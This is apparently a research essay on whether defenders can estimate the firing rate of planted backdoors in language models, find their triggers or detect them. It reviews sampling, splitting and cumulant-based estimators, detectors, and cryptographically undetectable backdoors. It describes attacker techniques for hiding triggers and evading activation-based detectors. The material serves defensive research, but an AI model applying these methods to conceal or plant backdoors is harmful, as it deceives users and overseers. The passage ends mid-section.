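How well importance sampling would work on the three-token model depends on how the model responds to part of the trigger. Suppose each correct token adds 10 to the target's logit, and the backdoor fires only when all three are present. With T = 1, ITGIS would make the correct token in each position e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others. Each correct token would then have a probability of about 0.31, and one input in 35 would contain the whole trigger. ITGIS would count each firing as 2.8 × 10^-13 of a failure, and the average would be close to the correct 7.9 × 10^-15. ITGIS could favor the correct tokens without first drawing them by chance, because the gradient covers the whole vocabulary.

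Suppose that one or two correct tokens have no effect on the logit. The gradient can then help identify a missing token only when the other two are already in place, which happens in 1.2 × 10^-9 of random inputs. The chance that 65,536 random inputs include at least one of these is about 1 in 13,000. Without one, the estimate is zero, as it would be for a clean model. MHIS would have the same difficulty because its walk uses the same gradients.

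Real backdoors vary in how they respond to partial or similar triggers. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest models, a single token from the trigger often fired the backdoor, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly did not fire on similar triggers. But these experiments measured only whether the backdoor fired, not whether a partial trigger raised the logit of the bad output. A search for the trigger can use such a rise even when it is too small to cause a failure.

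Some backdoors fire often enough that naive sampling could estimate the rate without anybody knowing the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests AI agents with backdoors triggered by combinations of words in a user's query. On 5,000 ordinary queries, one-word triggers produced false activations at rates of 0.8% to 1.2%, depending on the model, and five-word triggers at 0.1%, which is still about five failures. The results don't show whether partial triggers caused these activations.

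Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, also has to produce failures, but it builds them gradually. It keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad response:

1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend each of them by a few tokens in the usual way.
3. Group the partial responses that seem to have similar prospects of ending in a failure.
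4. Give each group about the same number of places, fill these with copies of its members, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

A small group of promising responses therefore gets many more continuations, each with a smaller weight. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but bad groups make it useless in practice. Liu and colleagues tried it on a story prompt that led to a toxic story with probability about 1.24 × 10^-5. With 14,336 responses and random groups, the estimate was zero in 91% of runs. Naive sampling with the same number of responses would give zero about 84% of the time.

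The best versions grouped responses first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score. They were about twice as efficient as naive sampling. Their estimates, averaged over 40 runs, were within 1% to 4% of the reference value, but this overstates their accuracy. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of about 2 × 10^-5, larger than the probability itself, and the reference value has a typical error of 28% because it came from about 13 toxic stories in a million. The method also worked on larger models and more common failures. For requests about illegal goods, it estimated that an 8-billion-parameter model would respond harmfully 0.31% of the time, compared with 0.25% in 10,000 naive samples.

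Because the prompt is fixed, this method can't estimate how often random prompts contain a trigger. It could be adapted to build the prompt token by token. If it kept 14,336 partial prompts in ten groups, and the grouping could distinguish prompts that had begun the trigger, there would be a 25% chance that at least one prompt had the right first token. That prompt would be copied about 1,400 times, giving a 2.8% chance of getting the second token right and then the same chance for the third. About one run in 5,000 would fire the backdoor, and its estimate would be about 4,000 times too high, while the other runs would estimate zero. This is far better than naive sampling, which would succeed about once in nine billion attempts, and a few million partial prompts would make success likely. But it only works if the first token detectably changes the activations before the trigger is complete.

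When any of these methods returns a positive estimate for the three-token model, it has also produced a prompt that contains the trigger, which solves most of the inversion problem. Conversely, Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling estimator if one can calculate p(x)/q(x). Such an estimator is useful when many different inputs cause the failure and a defender wants their total probability, but it doesn't help a defender who can't find any of those inputs.

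### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

QLD never needs to see the model fail, and neither does Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS. It uses multilevel splitting, which turns one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

Pr(failure) = Pr(reach level 1) × Pr(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × Pr(failure, given the last level).

Here the level is the target's margin, meaning its logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero. The method works as follows:

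1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D and fit a distribution to its final activations. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve, so it allows for more extreme values.
2. Take 2,000 of the recorded activations and calculate their margins.
3. Keep the 40% with the highest margins and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy by hundreds of small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would take the margin below the new cut-off.
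5. Repeat until the cut-off reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Estimating a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4^23 is roughly 10^-9. After the first step, the method works on lists of numbers instead of text, so it avoids searching through discrete tokens. It takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

The result is the probability of failure under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the probability under D. In one check, Parulekar and Liu varied the tails of the fitted distribution for 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the tails from their main experiments, one estimate was that low, and with still heavier tails, none were. The estimate can thus depend on the frequency of extreme activations that ordinary inputs hardly ever produce.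 The method may also reach activations that no text could produce.

A more basic problem with a planted trigger is that a clean model could have the same output layer as the three-token model and the same activations on every prompt without the trigger. QLD and GA-AMLS would then get identical data from the two models unless the trigger appeared in one of the 65,536 random prompts, which has a probability of about 5 × 10^-10. Without that, each method would return the same estimate for both models, apart from random variation in GA-AMLS. The estimate would also be the same if the trigger were ten tokens long and had a frequency of 10^-47. Any positive estimate would reflect how ordinary activations spread, not how often the trigger appears.

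QLD couldn't estimate this model's firing rate correctly. Its smallest positive estimate, from one synthetic activation in 4.3 billion, is 2.3 × 10^-10, about 30,000 times the actual rate. QLD would therefore return either zero or a value that is far too high.

A real backdoored model might not match any clean twin so exactly. About four in 65,536 random prompts contain one of the three trigger tokens in the right position, and these might have slightly higher margins. But four points have little effect on a distribution fitted to 65,536, and the method would still have to extrapolate to prompts containing all three tokens. Planting the backdoor might also change the activations on prompts that contain no part of the trigger. This would help only if the change depended on how rare the trigger is, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

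The limited evidence on activations suggests that a backdoor can stay largely separate from ordinary processing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces how a Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French. Through much of the network, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes the two languages. Simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the activations still label it English in the middle and later layers, although the model goes on to write French. Someone who studied only how the model handles ordinary English and French would have no reason to examine the trigger's direction.

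Khilar's detector finds trigger tokens in the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, so an estimator that read the weights might detect a backdoor that leaves no trace in ordinary activations.

### Calculating from the weights

The strongest results for this approach are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center. The results are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, and the inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

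Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer with summary numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, including relationships among three or more neurons at once. The method proceeds layer by layer:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow directly from the definition of D.
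2. At each set of weights, calculate how the weights combine the cumulants of the previous layer.
3. At each activation function, the step that makes the network nonlinear, replace the function with a polynomial approximation and update the cumulants, ignoring those above a chosen order K.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

If the last step of the network returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the network's average output is the failure probability. The method does not sample any inputs.

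Wu and colleagues proved, for polynomial activation functions, that a version of the method reaches a given high accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The proof applies as n grows with the number of layers fixed. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for networks with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, the method did worse than sampling.

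The rare-event test used 205 random networks in which each neuron in the last hidden layer returned 1 when its input exceeded 3. Cumulant propagation took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, naive sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10^-4. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, where naive sampling would need about six million samples to do as well. It continued to beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

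So for these networks, a method can estimate the probability of a rare event without producing an example of it. The firing rates of some planted triggers would be just as easy to estimate. For example, an attacker might add a neuron whose input follows a standard normal distribution and which switches on above 7.68. The probability of this is 8 × 10^-15, the same as the three-token trigger's frequency. The method could calculate how often the neuron switches on using only its weights and threshold. But a defender could also use the same weights to find an input that switches it on, so the trigger would not be secret.

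A backdoor learned in training is likely to be spread over many neurons. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even on a network with one hidden layer if its output weights have been trained. In random networks, the low-order cumulants are the largest, so the method loses little by leaving out the rest. Other weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest, and the method may then leave out the ones that matter. A backdoor that responds only to an exact combination of tokens could well have such weights. Nobody has yet extended the method to language models either, and the three-token model is one.

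### When the rate is easier to find than an input

The best argument that estimation can be easier than search is Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given hash. Importance sampling would therefore return zero for any particular output. But if we treat the hash as random, we can work out from the model's structure that the probability of that output is 2^-256, or about 10^-77, without finding an input that produces it.

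The Alignment Research Center gives an example closer to the kind of failure test it has in mind. Suppose the test counts an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability 10^-6. Naive sampling would need about 10^18 samples to see one catastrophe. Somebody who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 × 10^6 samples altogether, and multiply the results to get 10^-18. That estimate would be very rough, because each condition would occur only about once in its samples. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take around 3 × 10^8 samples in total, still far fewer than 10^18.

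The three-token trigger has the same structure, since each token appears in its place independently with a probability of 1/50,000. Suppose a defender could identify three neurons, each of which responds to one of the tokens, and could tell that the backdoor needs all three. The defender could count how often each neuron responds over a few million ordinary prompts, then multiply the three rates to get 8 × 10^-15. None of the prompts would need to contain the whole trigger.

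Those prompts would also reveal the trigger. The defender could look at which token was present each time one of the neurons responded, then combine the three tokens. For this backdoor, understanding the structure well enough to estimate the rate makes the trigger easy to find. The hash example is different because knowing how the function works doesn't help anyone run it backwards. An estimator has the greatest advantage over a search when a backdoor resembles the hash, but there is no evidence yet on how many learned backdoors do.

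Both examples also assume that the defender already knows the structure. A defender given only the weights would have to discover that the model computes a hash, or that three conditions must hold and are independent. If the conditions tend to occur together, as in Matolcsi's example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, multiplying their probabilities could give an estimate that is too low by a factor of up to 10^12.

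### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center thinks such structure can always help an estimator, and has stated this as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture applies to "mechanistic" estimators, a term the center explains by example but has not formally defined. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, a rough calculation suggests its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. A sampling estimator returns 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information returns 100/2^n, because it counts only the inputs that were checked, without assuming that the others behave the same way. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

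This caution suits backdoors. A tester who relies on samples might be reassured by a million normal responses, but those responses don't change a mechanistic estimate for untried prompts.

The principle states that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights itself, such that the estimator, given both:

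- takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on N random inputs, for any N;
- has an expected squared error no larger than one would get by averaging the N outputs;
- is mechanistic.

In an early version, the explanation could simply state the correct answer. To close this loophole, the center gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts, using the same explanation for all of them.

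Even if the principle is true, it guarantees little about rare failures, because an estimator only has to match sampling. With 65,536 runs, sampling estimates the three-token model's failure probability with a typical error of 3.5 × 10^-10. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only 7.9 × 10^-15, so it would easily meet the standard. It would keep meeting it until N reached about 126 trillion, the number of prompts in which the backdoor would be expected to fire once. The center hopes for much more in practice than the principle guarantees. It expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

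The principle also doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation. For the three-token model, a suitable explanation could consist of the three tokens and a description of what they do, which would take up a negligible part of the permitted length. The principle could therefore be true even if no one could estimate a backdoor's firing rate without first learning its trigger.

A stronger version addresses this problem. It claims that a program running alongside training can build the explanation as the network learns, using about as much computation as the training itself. The center would accept doubling the cost of training to avoid a catastrophe. But the estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true, and the center thinks requiring this would make estimation too slow to be practical. A developer can reasonably trust an explanation from its own program, but a buyer would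 have to get the explanation from the supplier, who may have planted the backdoor.

### Random weights and chosen weights

Wu and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds on average over networks with random weights. Average performance can be excellent even if the method fails badly on a very small share of networks. An attacker doesn't choose weights at random and could look for exactly those networks. Wu and colleagues leave learned and adversarially chosen weights as open problems, and think an estimator for either will probably need a record of how somebody arrived at the weights.

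Ordinary training already seems to cause difficulties for cumulant propagation. One experiment used it to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, adjusting the weights to lower the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the usual method of training on samples. One suggested explanation is that the small network's weights stopped being random as soon as training began.

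The hash example shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Suppose an attacker hides the three-token trigger by storing its SHA-256 hash in the model, which then misbehaves whenever the hash of the last three tokens matches the stored value. An estimator that detected the hash but treated the stored value as random would put the probability of a match at 2^-256, or about 10^-77. The correct trigger frequency is 8 × 10^-15, about 10^63 times higher, because the attacker calculated the stored value from three tokens, so at least one combination was certain to match. An estimator that took this into account could get the right answer without finding the tokens, but the finished weights alone don't show where the stored value came from.

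This doesn't undermine the original example, where the model hashes the whole input. If the input is long enough, an enormous number of inputs share each possible hash, so it doesn't matter which hash someone chooses. The problem arises when someone deliberately makes a rare event possible, for example by planting a trigger, when it would be practically impossible under random weights.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, argues that analysing a network's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if an attacker could scramble them with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique, which most cryptographers believe is possible, scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what running it would reveal. The researcher proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as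 it forms, but admits that the team doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

For planted triggers, the evidence so far therefore favours the sceptics. The methods that have worked on trained language models either have to produce failures or can't detect a trigger that is absent from their sample. The one method that avoids both limits works on random networks, not trained language models. But the sceptics haven't proved that the task is impossible for backdoors created by ordinary poisoning, and the hash example shows that estimating the rate doesn't always require finding a failing input first.

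### A test on planted triggers

An experiment on small models could settle much of this. Researchers could fine-tune three copies of one of the benchmark's four-layer transformers: one with a two-token trigger, one with a three-token trigger, and a clean one trained on the same ordinary text. If D drew each token uniformly from a list of 500, the triggers would have frequencies of 4 × 10^-6 and 8 × 10^-9. The bad output should be one that the clean copy never produces in 4.3 billion runs, which would put the background rate below about 7 × 10^-10 with 95% confidence, well under both frequencies.

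The researchers would need two versions of each backdoor. For one, they would use ordinary poisoning, which may leave partial triggers with some effect. For the other, they would add training examples that pair part of the trigger with the normal response, then check that partial triggers no longer raised the logit of the bad output. Each estimator would get 65,536 runs or the equivalent computation, and no information about which version it was testing. The researchers would log every prompt it ran and separately analyse any attempt in which it drew the trigger by chance.

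An estimator would do what its supporters hope for if it returned roughly 4 × 10^-6, 8 × 10^-9 and almost zero for the three copies without ever running a prompt that fired the backdoor. The result would be most convincing for backdoors with no partial effects, because they give a search nothing to follow. If the estimator succeeded only on backdoors with partial effects, and only after its samples had converged on the trigger, it would be a form of inversion. If it gave all three copies about the same probability, it would be measuring ordinary activations.

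The researchers should also run the test twice, first with only the finished weights and then with a full record of training. An estimator that needed the record couldn't help a buyer, but it could help a company check a model it had unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

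## Whether success at one task carries over to the others

If a method can estimate how often a backdoor fires only by converging on its trigger, it gives the defender both the estimate and the trigger. Solving any one of the three tasks might likewise help with the other two, so there are six cases.

| The defender has | The defender wants | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Trigger | A reason to search, and sometimes clues |
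| Verdict | Failure probability | Almost nothing |
| Trigger | Verdict | Usually a yes, if clean models don't react the same way |
| Trigger | Failure probability | A lower bound |
| Failure probability | Verdict | A yes, if the firing rate stands out from the background rate |
| Failure probability | Trigger | The trigger, if the estimator stays accurate on small parts of D |

### From a verdict to a trigger

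Correctly detecting a backdoor gives the defender a reason to search for its trigger, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't narrow the search. For the three-token model, all 1.25 × 10^14 possible triggers remain candidates. Some detectors return more than a yes or no, and the extra information can contain clues about the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a detector of this kind. It needs a clean public model to compare with the suspect, and works in three steps:

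1. Fine-tune the clean model until its internal activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run both models on a separate collection of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ on each one.
3. Rank the prompts by this difference and have a person look for a pattern among those at the top.

Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The two models should differ most on prompts that involve the backdoor.

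One of the test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on 518 groups of ten prompts and scored each group by how many standard deviations its difference lay above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts with the full trigger scored 204, prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.06, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series in general scored 2.74. Neither of the last two groups contains the full trigger, but someone who saw both near the top could guess what it was.

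If the scores of unrelated groups follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 should exceed 2.74 by chance, so the second clue is weak on its own. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups on topics close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain such topics.

These clues exist only if the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can come close to. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate an arbitrary string such as the three-token trigger. They tested two models in which a meaningless string unlocks harmful answers, and the differences were concentrated on harmful requests. That would help a defender work out what the backdoor does but not find the string that triggers it.

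An attacker can try to hide the clues by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. With the strongest version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. That rate might still satisfy some attackers. The researchers tried this on one backdoor and regard the result as preliminary.

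### From a verdict to a failure probability

A defender who has correctly detected a backdoor knows that some inputs make the model fail, but not how probable those inputs are. A detector that examines only the model can't measure the trigger frequency f, because f depends on D. Its output might still vary with the attack success rate a, if backdoors that work more often leave stronger traces in the model.

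TrojAI's test team investigated this using models that NIST had trained but left out of the contests because their backdoors worked too rarely. Reese and colleagues explain that an attacker may accept a low success rate if many people use the model or if the trigger will appear many times. Such an attack also needs fewer poisoned examples, which makes it harder to notice.

The first set came from the question-answering round of August 2023. The team measured a with the F1 score, which compares the model's answer with the one the attacker wanted. Models in the contest had to score above 0.75 on questions with the trigger. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, although they answered ordinary questions about as well as the contest models. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models and on the clean models from the contest.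 The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, so detectors built for strong backdoors were almost as good at finding weak ones.

The second set came from the language-model round of April 2024 and consisted of 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The team ran the best detector from each competing group. Four of these detectors had achieved a perfect AUC on the contest's own models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing.

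The difference may arise because the best detectors in the second round ran the models and searched for the planted text, which a weak backdoor produces less readily. The sample of twelve models is also very small. A backdoor with a low success rate may also come from different training settings, and those settings could themselves make it harder to detect.

Another of the team's experiments shows how much such settings can matter. The team trained simple classifiers on the activations of 40 models from the same round to predict whether a prompt was setting off the backdoor. The classifiers' performance had a correlation of about 0.8 with the backdoor's success rate. Most of this correlation came from where the poisoned examples placed the attacker's text. The average AUC was 0.998 when the text came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The correlation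 with success rate fell to 0.48 within the first group and was −0.20 within the second. The comparison of strong and weak backdoors did not hold the text's placement fixed.

Even a detector that measured *a* perfectly would reveal little about the firing rate. In the three-token model, reducing *a* from 0.99 to 0.2 would cut the firing rate by a factor of five, while requiring only one token would raise it by a factor of 2.5 billion without changing *a*.

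### From a trigger to a verdict

A trigger that reliably makes the model fail is usually good evidence of a backdoor. The exceptions are natural trojans and strings that a powerful search could also construct for a clean model. Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence that the model is clean.

A defender doesn't need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that part of a trigger is often enough to expose a backdoored model. For one of their models backdoored to write insecure code, their scanner returned a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. The string was enough to correctly identify the model as backdoored, but it would have been a poor basis for estimating how often the backdoor fires.

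### From a trigger to a failure probability

Suppose the defender has recovered a trigger t. The inputs that contain t are only some of the inputs on which the model might fail, so

p ≥ Pr(x contains t) × Pr(failure given that x contains t).

For the three-token model, the first factor is 8 × 10^-15. If the tokens worked in 99 of 100 test prompts, the defender could be 95% confident that the second factor was at least 0.95, so p would be at least 7.6 × 10^-15. If the model never fails without the trigger, the true value is 7.9 × 10^-15, which is close to the bound.

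A tester usually measures the second factor by adding t to ordinary prompts, but the formula refers to prompts from D that already contain t. The two are equivalent when D draws every token independently, but they may differ in real use. For example, a backdoor that fires on "Current year: 2024" at the start of a prompt might respond differently when a user asks about something that happened in 2024.

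The bound also leaves out any triggers the defender hasn't found. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, each target string had ten planted triggers. A defender who found only one of ten equally common triggers would get a bound ten times too low.

The error can be far greater if the recovered string is not the planted one. The winning team's strings in that contest worked almost every time but barely resembled the planted triggers. If D draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a given 20-token string has a frequency of about 10^-94. In ordinary text, a meaningless string might be almost as rare, while a planted trigger made of common words could appear every day. The bound from the meaningless string would be correct but would not help in deciding whether to use the model.

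### Triggers that work when they are inexact

Variants of the planted trigger can also fire the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of their five-token trigger, the smallest models reacted, but so did Llama models with 8 billion parameters, where the backdoor fired at high rates once a string had three or more of the tokens. Some models also responded to strings with a meaning similar to the trigger's. The results showed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender has to test each model separately.

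Such variants can make the bound far too low. In the three-token model, if any two of the tokens in the right positions fired the backdoor half the time, p would be about 75,000 times the bound from the exact trigger. If any one token in the right position did so, p would be nearly four billion times the bound.

A defender who has the trigger can improve the bound by testing its parts. A three-token trigger has seven combinations of tokens, including the complete trigger. The defender can measure how often each combination works, multiply that rate by the probability that a prompt contains exactly that combination, and add up the results. The total is still a lower bound because it leaves out synonyms and other variants that share no tokens with the trigger.

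If an attacker trains the backdoor not to fire on near misses, the trigger is harder to find but the simple bound is more accurate. The Harry Potter model was trained this way. Prompts near its trigger produce unusual activations but not the planted response, so they help a search without adding to p. Counting every prompt that produces unusual activations as a failure would overestimate how often the model fails.

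### Recovering the whole rule

A defender who knew the full rule by which the model decides to fire could account for every variant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't make this rule too hard to learn if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on m labelled examples produces a model that follows the rule, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a working copy of the rule.

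Kaneko tested this with prompts that list 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The backdoor's rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and fires if the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. In the easy version, the weights pick out one of the 16 numbers and ignore the rest. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's four language models followed this rule with accuracies of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's copies reached 0.85 to 0.93. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random, and the defender's copies stayed at about 0.5, which is guessing. The attacker's models did no better, although they had memorised much of their training data, so the attacker had failed to install the rule.

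The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which is a strong assumption when the trigger is unknown. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing inversion method to propose inputs and labelled them by running the backdoored model. The backdoor fired only when a prompt contained every string in a set of up to ten. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

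Even 95% accuracy is far too low for estimating a small failure probability. If a copy of the rule wrongly labels 5% of ordinary prompts as triggers, a defender who applied it to random prompts would estimate a trigger frequency of about 5%, whereas the true frequency for the three-token model is 8 × 10^-15. The copy's false-alarm rate would have to be well below that before the defender could use it to count triggers. Kaneko's evaluations used roughly equal numbers of triggers and non-triggers, so they don't test accuracy anywhere near this level.

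### From a failure probability to a verdict

Planting a backdoor raises the failure probability from b to fa + (1 − f)b, an increase of f(a − b). A defender who uses an estimate of p to decide whether a model has a backdoor must be able to detect that increase.

Whether an accurate estimator can detect a backdoor depends on the measure of accuracy. One measure is additive error, the difference between the estimate and p. An estimator that returned zero for every model would have an additive error of only 7.9 × 10^-15 on the three-token model, but it would never detect a backdoor.

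Accuracy in ratio is a stricter requirement. An estimator that is always within a factor of two can't return zero for the three-token model, because zero is not within a factor of two of any positive number. But this helps only if the backdoor noticeably changes the ratio.

| Background rate b | p with the three-token backdoor | Ratio to the clean model's p |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-18 | 7.9 × 10^-15 | 7,900 |
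| 10^-15 | 8.9 × 10^-15 | 8.9 |
| 10^-12 | 1.008 × 10^-12 | 1.008 |

If each estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, the defender can reliably separate two models whose failure probabilities differ by more than a factor of four. That accuracy is enough in the first two rows. In the last row, the background rate is about 125 times the firing rate, so each estimate would have to be within about 0.4% of the truth.

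The defender also needs to know what p would be without the backdoor. A clean model trained in a similar way could provide a comparison, but two clean models may well differ by more than 0.8% just because of different random seeds in training. So in the last row, even perfect estimates of p for both models might not show which one had the backdoor. The Alignment Research Center's plan for catching deceptive models avoids this problem by assuming a failure so elaborate that a benign model would practically never cause it.

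### From a failure probability to a trigger

A defender can search for the trigger using an estimator that is accurate in ratio for every input distribution. In the three-token model with b = 0, the defender divides the vocabulary into two halves and estimates p twice, drawing the last token from a different half each time. The estimate is positive for the half that contains the correct token and zero for the other. The defender keeps the half with the positive estimate and divides it again. Sixteen rounds are enough to identify one token out of 50,000, so 48 rounds identify all three.

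A background rate makes the early rounds the hardest. If this rate, b, is 10^-12, the two halves in the first round differ by only 1.6%. Each correct choice then doubles the firing rate, which reaches b after about seven rounds.

This method needs an estimator whose answers change when the defender removes the trigger from D, but a good estimator's answers may not change. The Alignment Research Center gives another example with a logical formula, this time in 3-CNF. Each clause specifies a value for each of up to three true-or-false variables, and an input satisfies the clause if at least one of those variables has its specified value. In a small example with three clauses and five variables, 20 of the 32 possible inputs satisfy all three clauses.

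Now suppose that a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a much larger formula. Somebody has chosen the formula so that there is an even chance that no input satisfies it and an even chance that exactly one of the N possible inputs does. Suppose also that nobody can efficiently tell which is the case. The average of the two possible failure probabilities is

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

With 300 variables, N is about 2 × 10^90, and the estimate is about 2.5 × 10^-91. This is reasonable for anyone who can't tell the two cases apart. Its error is at most 1/(2N), and if a satisfying input exists, it is within a factor of two of the true rate. But the defender still doesn't know whether the model has a working trigger, and has no way to find one.

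Halving D doesn't help either. If the defender fixes the first variable as true, N/2 inputs remain, with a ¼ chance of including a satisfying one. The new estimate is ¼ × 2/N = 1/(2N), the same as before. Fixing the variable as false gives the same estimate, so the defender learns nothing about which half to keep.

The center uses the example to argue that, to reach 1/(2N), an estimator must be able to give some weight to the formula having a solution, even though that may turn out to be contradictory. If the estimator had to report the exact failure rate on some collection of real inputs, its estimate would be positive only when the collection included the satisfying input, and would usually be zero.

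The example depends on how hard such formulas are. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a 3-CNF formula has any solution (the problem 3-SAT) takes exponential time in the worst case, can no longer be cited as support. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that the proof-checking program Lean verified. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the new algorithm takes less than exponential time and also counts the solutions. Dividing that count by N gives the failure probability p in this example, so a defender with enough time could calculate p, learn whether a trigger exists, and find it by halving.

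The new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports OpenAI's caution that practical improvements will take much more research. The 3-CNF example now needs the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can separate the two cases for formulas chosen in this way. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which requires only that some formulas be hard, not the ones typically drawn.

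### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography provides more extreme examples. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier plants a backdoor and secretly sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get their loans approved. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A black-box test can only run the classifier, while a white-box test can also examine its weights and training data.

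Their first backdoor works in any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The supplier adds a procedure to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and checks whether the rest is a valid signature for it. If it is, the procedure overrides the classifier's answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, even after seeing other people's signed applications.

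Black-box tests cannot detect this backdoor if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even by reading the weights. They did not try to hide the checking procedure itself, so a white-box test might still recognise it.

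A defender who did recognise it would know that there is a backdoor and what rule determines when it fires. The firing rate could be easy to calculate too. If each message has exactly one valid signature, 384 bits long, and D draws those bits at random, the backdoor fires with probability 2^-384, or about 2.5 × 10^-116. Even after detecting the backdoor and calculating how often it fires, the defender still couldn't produce an input that sets it off.

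White-box tests also fail to detect the second backdoor, but it applies to a simpler kind of network. The network adds up many cosines, each calculated from the input with randomly drawn weights, and its answer depends on whether the total is positive or negative. The supplier draws the weights from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. The supplier uses the correct training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

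The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions. In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft quantum algorithm that seemed to cast doubt on these assumptions. PostQuantum (2026), a site about quantum security, reports that a theorem by three other researchers is evidence against Simon's approach and that the status of the assumptions has not changed. A version of the backdoor for another simple network relies instead on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

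If these assumptions hold, the white-box backdoor limits all three tasks:

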